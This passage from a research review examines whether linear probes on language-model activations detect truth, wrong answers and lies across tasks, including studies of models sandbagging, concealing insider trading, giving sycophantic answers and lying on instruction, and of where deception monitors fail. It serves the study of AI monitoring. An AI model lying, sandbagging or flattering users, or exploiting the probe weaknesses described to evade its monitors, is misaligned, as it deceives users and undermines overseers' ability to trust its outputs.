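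In Qwen2.5-7B, directions sampled from the cone switched every answer, whether the cone had one dimension or five. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five. Single directions worked best between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, later than the point where t_G overtakes t_P in Llama.

These results do not show that true and false statements differ along five separate directions. A vector that simply makes the model output "Yes" would also meet the first two requirements. Yu and colleagues point out that only one basis vector of each cone has any similarity to the difference of means (a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 in Gemma-2-9B). But the other cosines are around a billionth, while random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have cosines of about 0.02, which suggests that the search procedure itself kept those vectors orthogonal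 to the difference of means. The shared and specific parts depend on how the true-false difference varies between tasks, which this experiment did not measure.

### Is the model or the probe at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that probes' failures on negated sentences come more from weak models than from weak probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference.

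However, "success" here means only an AUROC above 0.5. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, the one where the classes were furthest apart relative to the scatter within them. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the shared and reversing parts about equally strong. This model might also have passed on every topic if tested a few layers later. The trend with capability could therefore partly reflect how far each model's processing had advanced at the chosen layer.

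Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, blame the probe instead. They retrained their probes on each altered version of the statements, so a low score would mean a weaker signal rather than a failure to transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a retrained nonlinear probe did as well on negated statements as on the originals.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the differences g + s and g − s point in the same direction, while Haller and colleagues tested whether g − s is large enough to detect. Both findings can be true, because a model can represent truth clearly in both forms but in different directions.

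Typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish all weakened the signal itself, lowering the AUROC of even the retrained probes. AUROC fell at about the same rate for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust of the models, so the benefit that Bao and colleagues found for negation does not extend to every change of form. The shared/specific decomposition can't explain these losses, because when even a retrained probe does worse, the classes have moved closer together relative to the noise, and better alignment between tasks would not separate them again.

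### Instructions and context

In most of these experiments, the model's input is only the statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested adding "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For F0 to F2, the probe directions with and without this prompt were almost orthogonal. Transfer suffered too, although the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to transfer. The performance of probes trained without the question dropped sharply on prompted F0 and F1 statements at some layers, and was much worse on prompted F3 to F5 throughout.

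The question also improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on A1 had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 without a question and 1.00 with one. A probe trained on A2 transferred weakly without a question but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, probes trained on the counting tasks gained the most.

This apparent increase in the shared part may reflect the answer that the model is about to give. Two controls support this interpretation. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" left the directions close to those without a prompt. Replacing the question with random words while keeping "Answer:" did not improve transfer. The gain therefore seems to require both a request for a verdict and a place to give it. A detector that relies on the upcoming verdict could fail when that verdict is a lie.

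Context has a similar effect. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth vectors with and without background text in four models. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal in early layers and most similar in the middle ones. In later layers they often became less similar again if the text contradicted what the model had learned in training.

But for each statement, they defined the truth vector as the difference between the model's representations of a prompt to support it and a prompt to refute it. The statement's truth determines only the sign of this difference, and the sign cancels in the angle between the vectors with and without context. The angles therefore show how stably the model represents the side it is told to take, which may differ from how it represents truth.

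### Which token to read

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, placed about 5,200 true and false statements in short prewritten dialogues. They call the false statements lies, but the models did not write them, so the target is statement truth. In two 8-billion-parameter models, probes trained on plain statements transferred well to dialogues that ended with the statement, but very poorly to dialogues in which small talk followed it.

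Ending every dialogue with a fixed request to check for lies greatly improved transfer from short to long dialogues, but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the short ones. A request to count letters also improved transfer, but less. Part of the benefit came from giving every input the same ending, and the rest from directing the model back to truth. Poor transfer without such an ending could mean either that the truth signal at the last token is weak, or that it is strong but points in another direction.

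The researchers also subtracted the mean activation of each format and topic. This removes the shifts that make a fixed threshold fail, but when a detector is in use, the mean of a new format would not be available in advance.

Moving the probe by one token can change the result. Vicidomini probed activations at either the full stop or the last word before it, which in these datasets is the word that makes the statement true or false. With the last word, the AUROC at the embedding layer, before the model has processed the sentence, averaged 0.534 across six models instead of the chance level of 0.5. The advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction also shrank, from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini concludes that a truth signal read from the last word can look one-dimensional because it partly consists of the word's identity. Probing at the full stop avoids this problem, but other wording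 differences could still help the probe.

### Harder statements

Poulis and colleagues found that probes detected truth less well when the model had to combine several steps. For F0 to F3, probes were almost perfect on their own task from the early or middle layers. For arithmetic and for F4 and F5, truth became readable only in later layers, and less clearly. F3 is formally a counting task, but a model can solve it by checking whether both cities are in the country. Performance dropped with three cities, where this shortcut no longer works, and increasing the list to five made little further difference.

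A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, whereas one trained on F4 reached 0.82. This fits the decomposition well, because F4 has a usable truth direction but F3 shares little of it. Training on a harder task did not solve the problem in arithmetic either, since a probe trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3. But with the question prompt, even a probe trained on A3 reached only 0.59 on that task, so there was hardly any linear signal to transfer.

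The AUROCs alone do not show why the signal was weak. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the tasks, and the harder statements are also longer. None of the models wrote out its reasoning before the probe was applied, and doing so might have made the signal clearer.

Missing knowledge can also weaken the signal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, and a full logistic probe had 0.989. On CounterFact, a set of more obscure facts of which the model could complete about a third, the AUROCs were 0.792 and 0.854. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the single direction fell to 0.638 while the full probe stayed at 0.841. Vicidomini attributes this gap to truth directions that vary with the kind of fact. But the single direction follows the largest variation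 between paired statements, whatever its cause, so it may have missed a shared truth direction that accounted for less of the variation.

Bao and colleagues found better transfer to some more complex material. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements had AUROCs above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three of the six topics they did markedly worse with "or". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

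This last result cannot occur in the toy model, because with unlimited data no linear probe can beat one trained on the test task. But the MMLU probes had about 4,000 training examples in 4,096 dimensions, so they probably overfitted. When labels are scarce or noisy, clean examples from another task can train a better probe than examples from the test task itself.

In a final experiment, Bao and colleagues applied a probe trained on statements to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, and 55% of these answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore rejected 7% of the correct answers and just over a third of the wrong ones.

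## Detecting a model's own wrong answers across tasks

Researchers who test probes on simple statements write the statements themselves, so they can match the true and false ones in length, wording and topic. An error detector has to judge text that the model wrote. To collect examples, researchers ask the model questions with known answers, let it reply freely and compare each reply with the answer key. They don't choose which replies are wrong, and most errors will come from hard questions, unfamiliar topics and long calculations. A probe can therefore predict errors by detecting these features rather than whether the answer is right. Servedio (2025) also argues that findings from synthetic true-false datasets carry over poorly to model-generated text.

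Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and a test set contains equal numbers of both. A detector that only recognizes hard questions has an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting wrong answers. It can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. It may also fail on a new task where questions are hard for another reason, such as large numbers instead of obscure names.

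### How much of the signal comes from the question

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, measured this by training probes on a different model's activations. For example, they showed questions to Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B would answer them correctly. If such a probe does as well as one trained on Qwen's own activations, it must be relying on information in the question that any model can extract.

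On full test sets, a model's own activations gave no advantage in mathematics, and on factual questions only Gemma-2-9B's did, by about 0.02 AUROC. One reason is that any two models were right or wrong together on 72–83% of the questions. The researchers also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, each model's own activations were better on all three factual datasets, by 0.015 to 0.034, but still not in mathematics. The probes read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the results don't rule out a stronger signal in the answer.

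The choice of questions can add further cues. If the hard questions in a dataset are about events after the model's training cutoff, a probe can succeed by detecting a recent year. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) added obscure questions about earlier events and compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its wording, domain and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers over all questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure ones.

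By contrast, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. When Kazei transferred the probe between datasets, it kept about 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common class. He points out that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly, while the reports on the other two model families describe nothing similar. This fits the earlier prediction that a variable becomes more abstract when more of a model's outputs depend on it. With only three model families, though, other differences in training could explain the result.

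How easily a detector catches an error also depends on the error's cause. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. In their experiments, when the model recalled the wrong fact, its activations largely overlapped with those of correct answers. Wrong answers that didn't draw on recalled knowledge formed separate clusters that were easy to detect. A detector could therefore do well on average and still miss most errors of the first kind.

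### An early report of weak transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested error probes on ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. They showed that a probe's performance depends on which token it uses. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe on the last token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.71, while a probe on the exact answer had 0.85. In mathematics, the figures were 0.74 and 0.92.

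When the researchers applied the probes to other datasets, most scores were above 0.5. But each score was the larger of the probe's AUROC and 1 minus its AUROC. A probe that ranked answers almost perfectly backwards would count as a success, and even a probe that guessed at random would average slightly above 0.5. On new datasets, the probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) within the exact answer. The main exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts for TriviaQA and for questions about film roles.

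Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness and no universal one. The baseline comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that whatever these probes shared across tasks was already mostly visible in the output. A general signal of uncertainty would produce the same result.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that activations contain information about more than a question's difficulty. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model had no stable preference for the correct answer. Difficulty cannot explain the improvement, because all 30 answers are to the same question. However, each probe was trained on the task it was choosing answers for, so this doesn't show that the signal transfers to other tasks.

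### Seven tasks and three models

Azizian and colleagues (2025) made the most direct case against a shared code for correctness. The title of their paper describes the geometries of truth as orthogonal across tasks. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 Mini on seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA ask for facts from memory.
- BioASQ asks biomedical questions.
- GSM8K and SVAMP contain mathematical word problems.
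- SQuAD asks about a passage that comes with the question.

Each dataset had its own linear probes, trained on activations at the last token of the answer and the token before it, at the last layer and about three quarters of the way through the model. Probes transferred among the three fact-recall datasets, but biology and mathematics fell outside this group. Most cosines between probe directions were below 0.5. Cosine correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer.

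They also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and checked which coordinates of the activation each probe used. The overlap was above 30% for pairs of fact-recall datasets but below 15% for most other pairs. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, answers clustered by task, and right and wrong answers separated only within those clusters.

They then trained a linear probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did worse than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more flexible detector, which used a gate to combine 16 small neural networks, did no better than the six-dataset probe. It still fell short when they tuned its settings on the test task. They also tried to rebuild the seventh task's direction from the other six, but the result did not match that task's own probe.

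With its default threshold, the linear probe accepted 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones on the unseen task, a balanced accuracy of only 0.59. In a fifth of the runs, it accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out data to limit how many wrong answers get through. The standard version accepted 56% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, which raised balanced accuracy to about 0.66. Because conformal prediction mainly changes the threshold, part of the lost accuracy probably came from a badly placed threshold rather than a bad ranking of the answers. A stricter version of conformal prediction accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of correct ones.

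### Can nearly orthogonal probes share a component?

Tasks can share a component large enough to be useful even when their probes have low cosines with each other, one task's probe can't be reconstructed accurately from the others, and the reconstruction performs worse than the task's own probe. Such results therefore don't establish Azizian and colleagues' conclusion that a model has many irreconcilable geometries of truth. In the toy model from earlier, every task's difference is a shared part g plus a specific part twice as long, so the cosine between any two tasks' probes is 0.2. The best reconstruction of a seventh direction from the other six has a cosine of only 0.35 with it, so it misses 88% of the squared length. Yet this reconstruction has an AUROC of 0.86 on the seventh task, compared with 0.999 for that task's own probe.

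The plain cosine can also mislead because it gives weight to dimensions in which activations hardly vary, and because estimation error lowers it. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used small sets of labeled questions to find directions that separate right from wrong options in multiple-choice tests. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction from ARC, a set of science questions, had a cosine below 0.16 with the direction from high-school biology questions. Yet choosing the options that scored highest on the ARC direction raised accuracy on the biology questions by 20 points over choosing by the options' probabilities. The direction from the biology questions brought no gain, probably because it came from too few examples.

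The sparse probes are weak evidence as well. If two coordinates carry the same signal, a sparse probe needs only one, and small differences in noise can determine which one it uses. So two sparse probes can read the same variable without sharing any coordinates.

The clusters don't explain a failure to rank answers either. Even a perfectly factorized code would produce clusters by task if activations differed more between tasks than between right and wrong answers. The distance between tasks affects how well a fixed threshold works but not the AUROC. Ranking depends on whether the direction from right to wrong answers is the same in each cluster, and a two-dimensional map that distorts directions can't show that.

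The balanced accuracies of 0.59 and 0.66 suggest some transfer on average, though not enough for a reliable detector. A leave-one-task-out AUROC of 0.5 on every new task would be much stronger evidence against a shared component. The accuracies don't show whether the probes share a signal of correctness or only one of uncertainty. The section on training compares these results with more successful attempts at joint training. A probe can also fail when the new task has a very clear signal of its own. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe trained on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinations, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The paper attributes the failure to the signal's orientation rather than its absence.

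Azizian and colleagues are still right to warn against applying a probe trained on one task to other tasks. Their results resemble the recordings of human error neurons, some of which respond in one task and others in two, but in the language models the task-specific part of the signal seems to be larger than the shared part.

### Labels that cancel answer-only cues

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. They sampled answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe then had to tell whether the added word was appropriate:

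| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| correct | True | agreement |
| correct | False | disagreement |
| wrong | True | disagreement |
| wrong | False | agreement |

The four combinations of a right or wrong answer with either added word occur equally often. Even if wrong answers tend to be longer, length alone doesn't predict the label, because each long answer counts as an agreement with one added word and as a disagreement with the other. The same goes for style, topic and difficulty, and the added word alone doesn't predict the label either.

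The researchers trained small neural networks on TriviaQA with these labels and tested them, without retraining, on HaluEval and PopQA. They compared them with networks that had ordinary correct/wrong labels and read the end of the answer. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | agreement | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | correct/wrong | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
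| Llama-3.2-3B | agreement | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | correct/wrong | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | agreement | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | correct/wrong | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The agreement labels gave better transfer in five of the six cases. For Gemma and Llama, they did so despite lower scores on TriviaQA itself. This would be expected if probes trained on the ordinary labels had used cues specific to TriviaQA.

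But the two setups also use different tokens. The added word comes after the answer and prompts the model to compare the two, much as the question "Is the following correct?" helped some statement probes. Separating the two effects would require training a probe on the added word with correct/wrong labels, which Bhandari and colleagues leave for future work. The position clearly matters. When they applied the agreement networks to the end of the answer in TriviaQA, without the added word, Gemma's network still had an AUROC of 0.70, but Llama's and Qwen's were not significantly above chance.

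Neural networks also beat linear probes in five of the six transfer tests. Bhandari and colleagues take this to mean that a single linear direction misses part of the correctness signal. But the label here is agreement, which is an exclusive-or of correctness and the added word. As with negated sentences, a linear probe can detect agreement only where the model has already compared the two, even if correctness is represented linearly. The gap may therefore come from the label and be weak evidence about how models represent correctness.

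A neural network can also make this comparison itself, which lets it use cues such as answer length again. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong, and that both lengths are equally common. A network could predict "agreement" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", and "disagreement" otherwise, and be right 70% of the time. The balanced labels prevent a network from using any cue on its own, but not from combining a cue with the added word. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks might be doing this.

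The linear probes are less open to this problem, since they can use the product of length and the added word only if the model has already computed it. The best of them, LDA, had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. These scores are lower, but they are probably safer evidence that something other than answer length or style transfers. For Llama, LDA did better on PopQA (0.66) than on TriviaQA (0.61), which is consistent with the portable signal Kazei found in the same model. In Qwen, the plain difference of means was barely above chance on TriviaQA's validation questions (0.54), so choosing a probe by its score on the training task would have ruled it out, yet it beat every other probe on PopQA (0.67).

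The PopQA scores are also hard to interpret because many of the questions are ambiguous. The models sometimes asked which person or thing a question referred to, and the scoring counted these requests as wrong answers. They made up 4% of Gemma's replies, 16% of Qwen's and 22% of Llama's. The researchers suggest that this lowered transfer, because the models gave few such replies on TriviaQA. But it could instead have raised transfer if the requests were easy for the probes to detect.

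Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the signal needs in Gemma. They kept only the directions in which the TriviaQA activations were largest and retrained the network on those. With 256 of the 2,304 dimensions, the AUROC on PopQA was as good as before, at 0.66. It fell to 0.58 with 64 dimensions. With 16, the PopQA result was no longer significant, although the AUROC was still 0.69 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on HaluEval. With four, the probes scored below chance on PopQA at 14 of the 16 layers tested.

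The transferable signal itself could still have 64 dimensions or fewer. Even a single direction would be lost if activations varied little along it in TriviaQA, because this method discards the directions with the least variance first. Compressing activations can remove what a detector needs on a new dataset while hardly affecting its score on the old one.

HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA are all sets of factual questions, and Azizian and colleagues also found transfer among such datasets. The results of Bhandari and colleagues are therefore consistent with the failures to transfer between facts, biology and mathematics. Their results suggest that transfer among factual datasets can persist under stricter controls, but nobody has yet shown that agreement labels help a probe transfer from trivia to arithmetic.

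### What activations add to the model's outputs

A probe that transfers may still be of little use if the model's outputs already reveal the same errors. A model computes its output probabilities from the last layer's activations, so the activations always contain at least as much information as the probabilities do. But to add anything, a probe has to extract more information than the probabilities already show.

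In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured the difference in two cybersecurity tasks. They first built a strong detector without activations, using the text of the question and answer, surface features such as length, the model's token probabilities, and how well repeated answers agreed. They then added a probe's score.

In the first task, models had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it contained an invented identifier. The probe raised AUROC by about 0.004. There was little room for improvement, because a classifier given only the identifier already had an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The same identifier could appear in both training and test data, so this classifier may have memorized which ones were invented. In the second task, models answered multiple-choice questions,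 and the probe raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 0.039 when the baseline also used the full text of each response.

Gains look larger against a simpler but weak baseline. Armstrong and colleagues scored each option by its average log probability per token, given only the question. On ARC, this baseline picked the right option only 35 to 48% of the time, when guessing would give about 25%. Their direction beat it by up to 32 points on science and general-knowledge questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The comparison doesn't show how the direction would do against a stronger use of the model's output, such as listing the options with letters and asking the model to pick one.

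The gains may be largest on TruthfulQA because the most often repeated answers to its questions are wrong, so the output probabilities can mislead. But these gains required 50 labeled examples from TruthfulQA. The ARC direction added only 5 to 13 points, so some of the gain may come from the style of TruthfulQA's correct answers.

These comparisons also used answer options that the researchers supplied. Armstrong and colleagues also used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written itself to each TriviaQA question. This gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for always taking the model's most likely answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. Orgad and colleagues' probes did improve such choices, but the probes had been trained on answers to the same kind of question.

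An error probe is thus easiest to justify when its labels come from the task it will be used on, or when output signals take a lot of compute. Measuring agreement requires the model to answer many times, while a linear probe needs only one dot product per answer. On an unseen task, the probe has to outperform the model's own probabilities, which need no training and so don't depend on a training task. Probes are easier to justify when the model has a reason to give a false answer, because its output probabilities may then favor the lie.

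## Detecting different kinds of lie

A model may lie because it was instructed to, because a user expects a certain answer, or because it was trained to keep a secret. These cases all fit the same definition of a lie, but the model's activations may have little in common across them. Ying and colleagues measured how well linear probes transfer between ten sets of examples, ranging from plain statements to scenarios in which the model has a motive to deceive.

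### Five kinds of truth and two difficult kinds of lie

Five of the sets cover ordinary truth:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

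For each of the first four kinds, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims and as many false versions. Some false versions add "not", some change a quantity and some swap in a wrong fact, so no single wording identifies them all. The ethical set has 4,000 items from an existing dataset.

Three more sets come from earlier work on deception, and in all three the model writes its own replies. It conceals insider trading in one, deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging) in another, and lies as part of a role in the third.

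The sycophantic set uses science questions from MMLU. The researchers first asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each question and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding the biography of an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who states an answer. The response counts as a lie if the expert prefers a different answer and the model switches to it, and as honest if the expert prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it. Because the model agrees with the expert in both cases, a detector can't rely on agreement and has to tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the expert.

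The model switched its answer on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it was unsure. Some of these switches may be sincere, since deferring to a professor when unsure isn't lying. Keeping only the cases where the model's original answer was correct, or had a probability above 0.5, gave similar results, but neither filter rules out an honest change of mind.

The last set is the expectation-inverted one described at the start, in which true statements count as lies because they follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

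Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own set. Probes trained on one kind of ordinary truth transferred well to the other four kinds and to some of the deception scenarios. On the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, their AUROC was only about 0.55. The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. The covariance-weighted cosine, which compares how two probes score the new data, accounted for this pattern with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

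A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single set. The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the reverse of ordinary truth labels, so a probe that detected only whether a statement is true would rank one of the two kinds of set backwards. As with negated sentences, a linear probe can rank both correctly only if the model has already combined two variables. Here the variables are truth and instruction, which the model might combine into whether the statement is what the prompt asked for. The joint probe may therefore respond to broken expectations as well as to falsehood.

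However, the joint probe's training data included labeled examples of every kind of lie, so its scores show that one direction can work for ten known sets but do not show whether it would work for a new one. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade a broadly trained detector.

### Erasing directions to see what is left

To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

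1. Train a probe on all the sets and scale its direction to length 1, which gives a vector u.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (u·x)u, so that nothing along u remains.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat.

In their version, the researchers first removed several directions trained on all the sets, then several trained on smaller groups of sets, and then trained probes on one set at a time. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on insider trading, and the next few also worked across all the sets. The probes trained last still did well on their own sets but were mostly near chance on the others, so each set has some true-false difference of its own.

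The general directions aren't necessarily separate truth variables. In the two-dimensional LDA example from the first section, the probe direction also corrects for correlated noise, so removing it leaves part of the difference behind, and a second probe still reaches an AUROC of 0.75. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP isn't an ideal way to erase a concept. The specific directions are also ambiguous, because if false statements in one set happen to share some wording, a probe that detects the wording will seem to have found a truth direction specific to that set.

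LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), from Belrose and colleagues (2023), avoids leaving part of the difference behind. For two classes with mean difference δ, overall mean μ and LDA direction w, it replaces each activation with

x − δ × w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)

LEACE estimates how far an activation x lies along the true-false difference δ, then subtracts that much of δ. Afterwards the two classes have the same mean, so a linear probe has no signal to use. LEACE also changes the activations as little as possible on average.

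Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase one kind of ordinary truth at a time from all the activations, then retrained every probe. Probes for the other kinds remained near perfect on their own datasets, so they did not depend on what LEACE had removed. But they now transferred to some datasets and failed completely on others, and which ones failed depended on the kind of truth erased.

The toy model with one shared part and one specific part per task can't produce this result, because erasing one task in it lowers every remaining transfer between tasks by the same amount, from an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.67. Failures on only some sets suggest that some kinds of truth share parts that others lack. When the researchers fitted a model of overlapping directions to all their transfer results, it gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six sets. The fit penalized using many directions,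 so it gives a compact description of the results rather than a full count of the directions.

### Before and after assistant training

Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which can predict text but have not yet had the post-training that teaches a model to act as an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base model but 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar gap, but only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more strongly.

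This fits the earlier suggestion that rewarding agreement with users could change how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues propose that the new geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't establish that link, because the same training could cause both changes independently. The 0.74 result is also weak, so detecting sycophantic lies would require examples of them even in a base model.

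The researchers also tested whether the directions affect answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing activations along specific truth directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average. Pushing them along the general direction lowered the odds by about 7%, and the direction from the sycophantic set lowered them further.

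One explanation the researchers offer is that a general probe adds up several specific directions that the model uses, but the model doesn't use their sum. If so, the probe would be good for monitoring the model but bad for steering it. However, the test contained no lies and measured factual recall, which resembles the datasets used to find many of the specific directions, so it provides little evidence about whether the general direction affects honesty.

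### Detecting the instruction to lie

Instructions change a model's activations before it answers, and a probe can misclassify this change as a lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the honest instruction and 10% under the dishonest one. Other models followed the dishonest instruction less often, and Mistral-7B still answered correctly 92% of the time when told to lie.

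Long and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes predicted which word the model would output under all three instructions, and did so best at layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains under the dishonest instruction and that later layers switch the answer.

Their experiment leaves another possibility open because they trained a separate probe for each instruction. When a model obeys the instruction to lie, its answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on such cases could detect either the truth, with the labels swapped, or the word the model is about to output. Applying the probe from the honest condition to the dishonest one would help to separate the two. A probe that had learned truth would predict the opposite of the model's output, while one that had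 learned the upcoming word would predict the output correctly.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. The average feature activations under honest and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The dishonest instruction changed them sharply, mostly between layers 10 and 16 in Llama, and a few features were active almost exclusively under one instruction. But these averages include both true and false statements, so they show that the instruction moves all the activations, not that it reverses the difference between true and false.

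The standard deception probe learns from this kind of movement. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world.
2. Insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases.
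3. Discard the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at something like "The blue whale is the", before its truth is settled.
4. Train a logistic regression on the remaining tokens to tell which instruction the model received.

The label therefore depends on the instruction, not on whether the statement is true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues hoped to capture an intention to deceive, and their probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealed insider trading. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a cutoff that flagged 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff, and after they corrected it, the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

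Natarajan and colleagues then applied the method to Gemma-2-9B and got a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten sets of lies. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but 0.374 on known facts from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. New probes trained on each set's own labels scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the classes in those sets were easy to separate, but the original probe used the wrong direction.

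Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for less than 3%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. The same result would be expected if the probes detected the character that the prompt describes, and probes of this kind do tend to flag fiction and role-play.

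### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four models. Its seven sets differ in what the model lies about and why. In one set, the model has to say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, for example about biological weapons. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model reliably gives the answer in other circumstances, but honest if it really doesn't know. Because the two replies can be identical, the conversation alone doesn't show which one is the lie, a difficulty that plain statements don't have.

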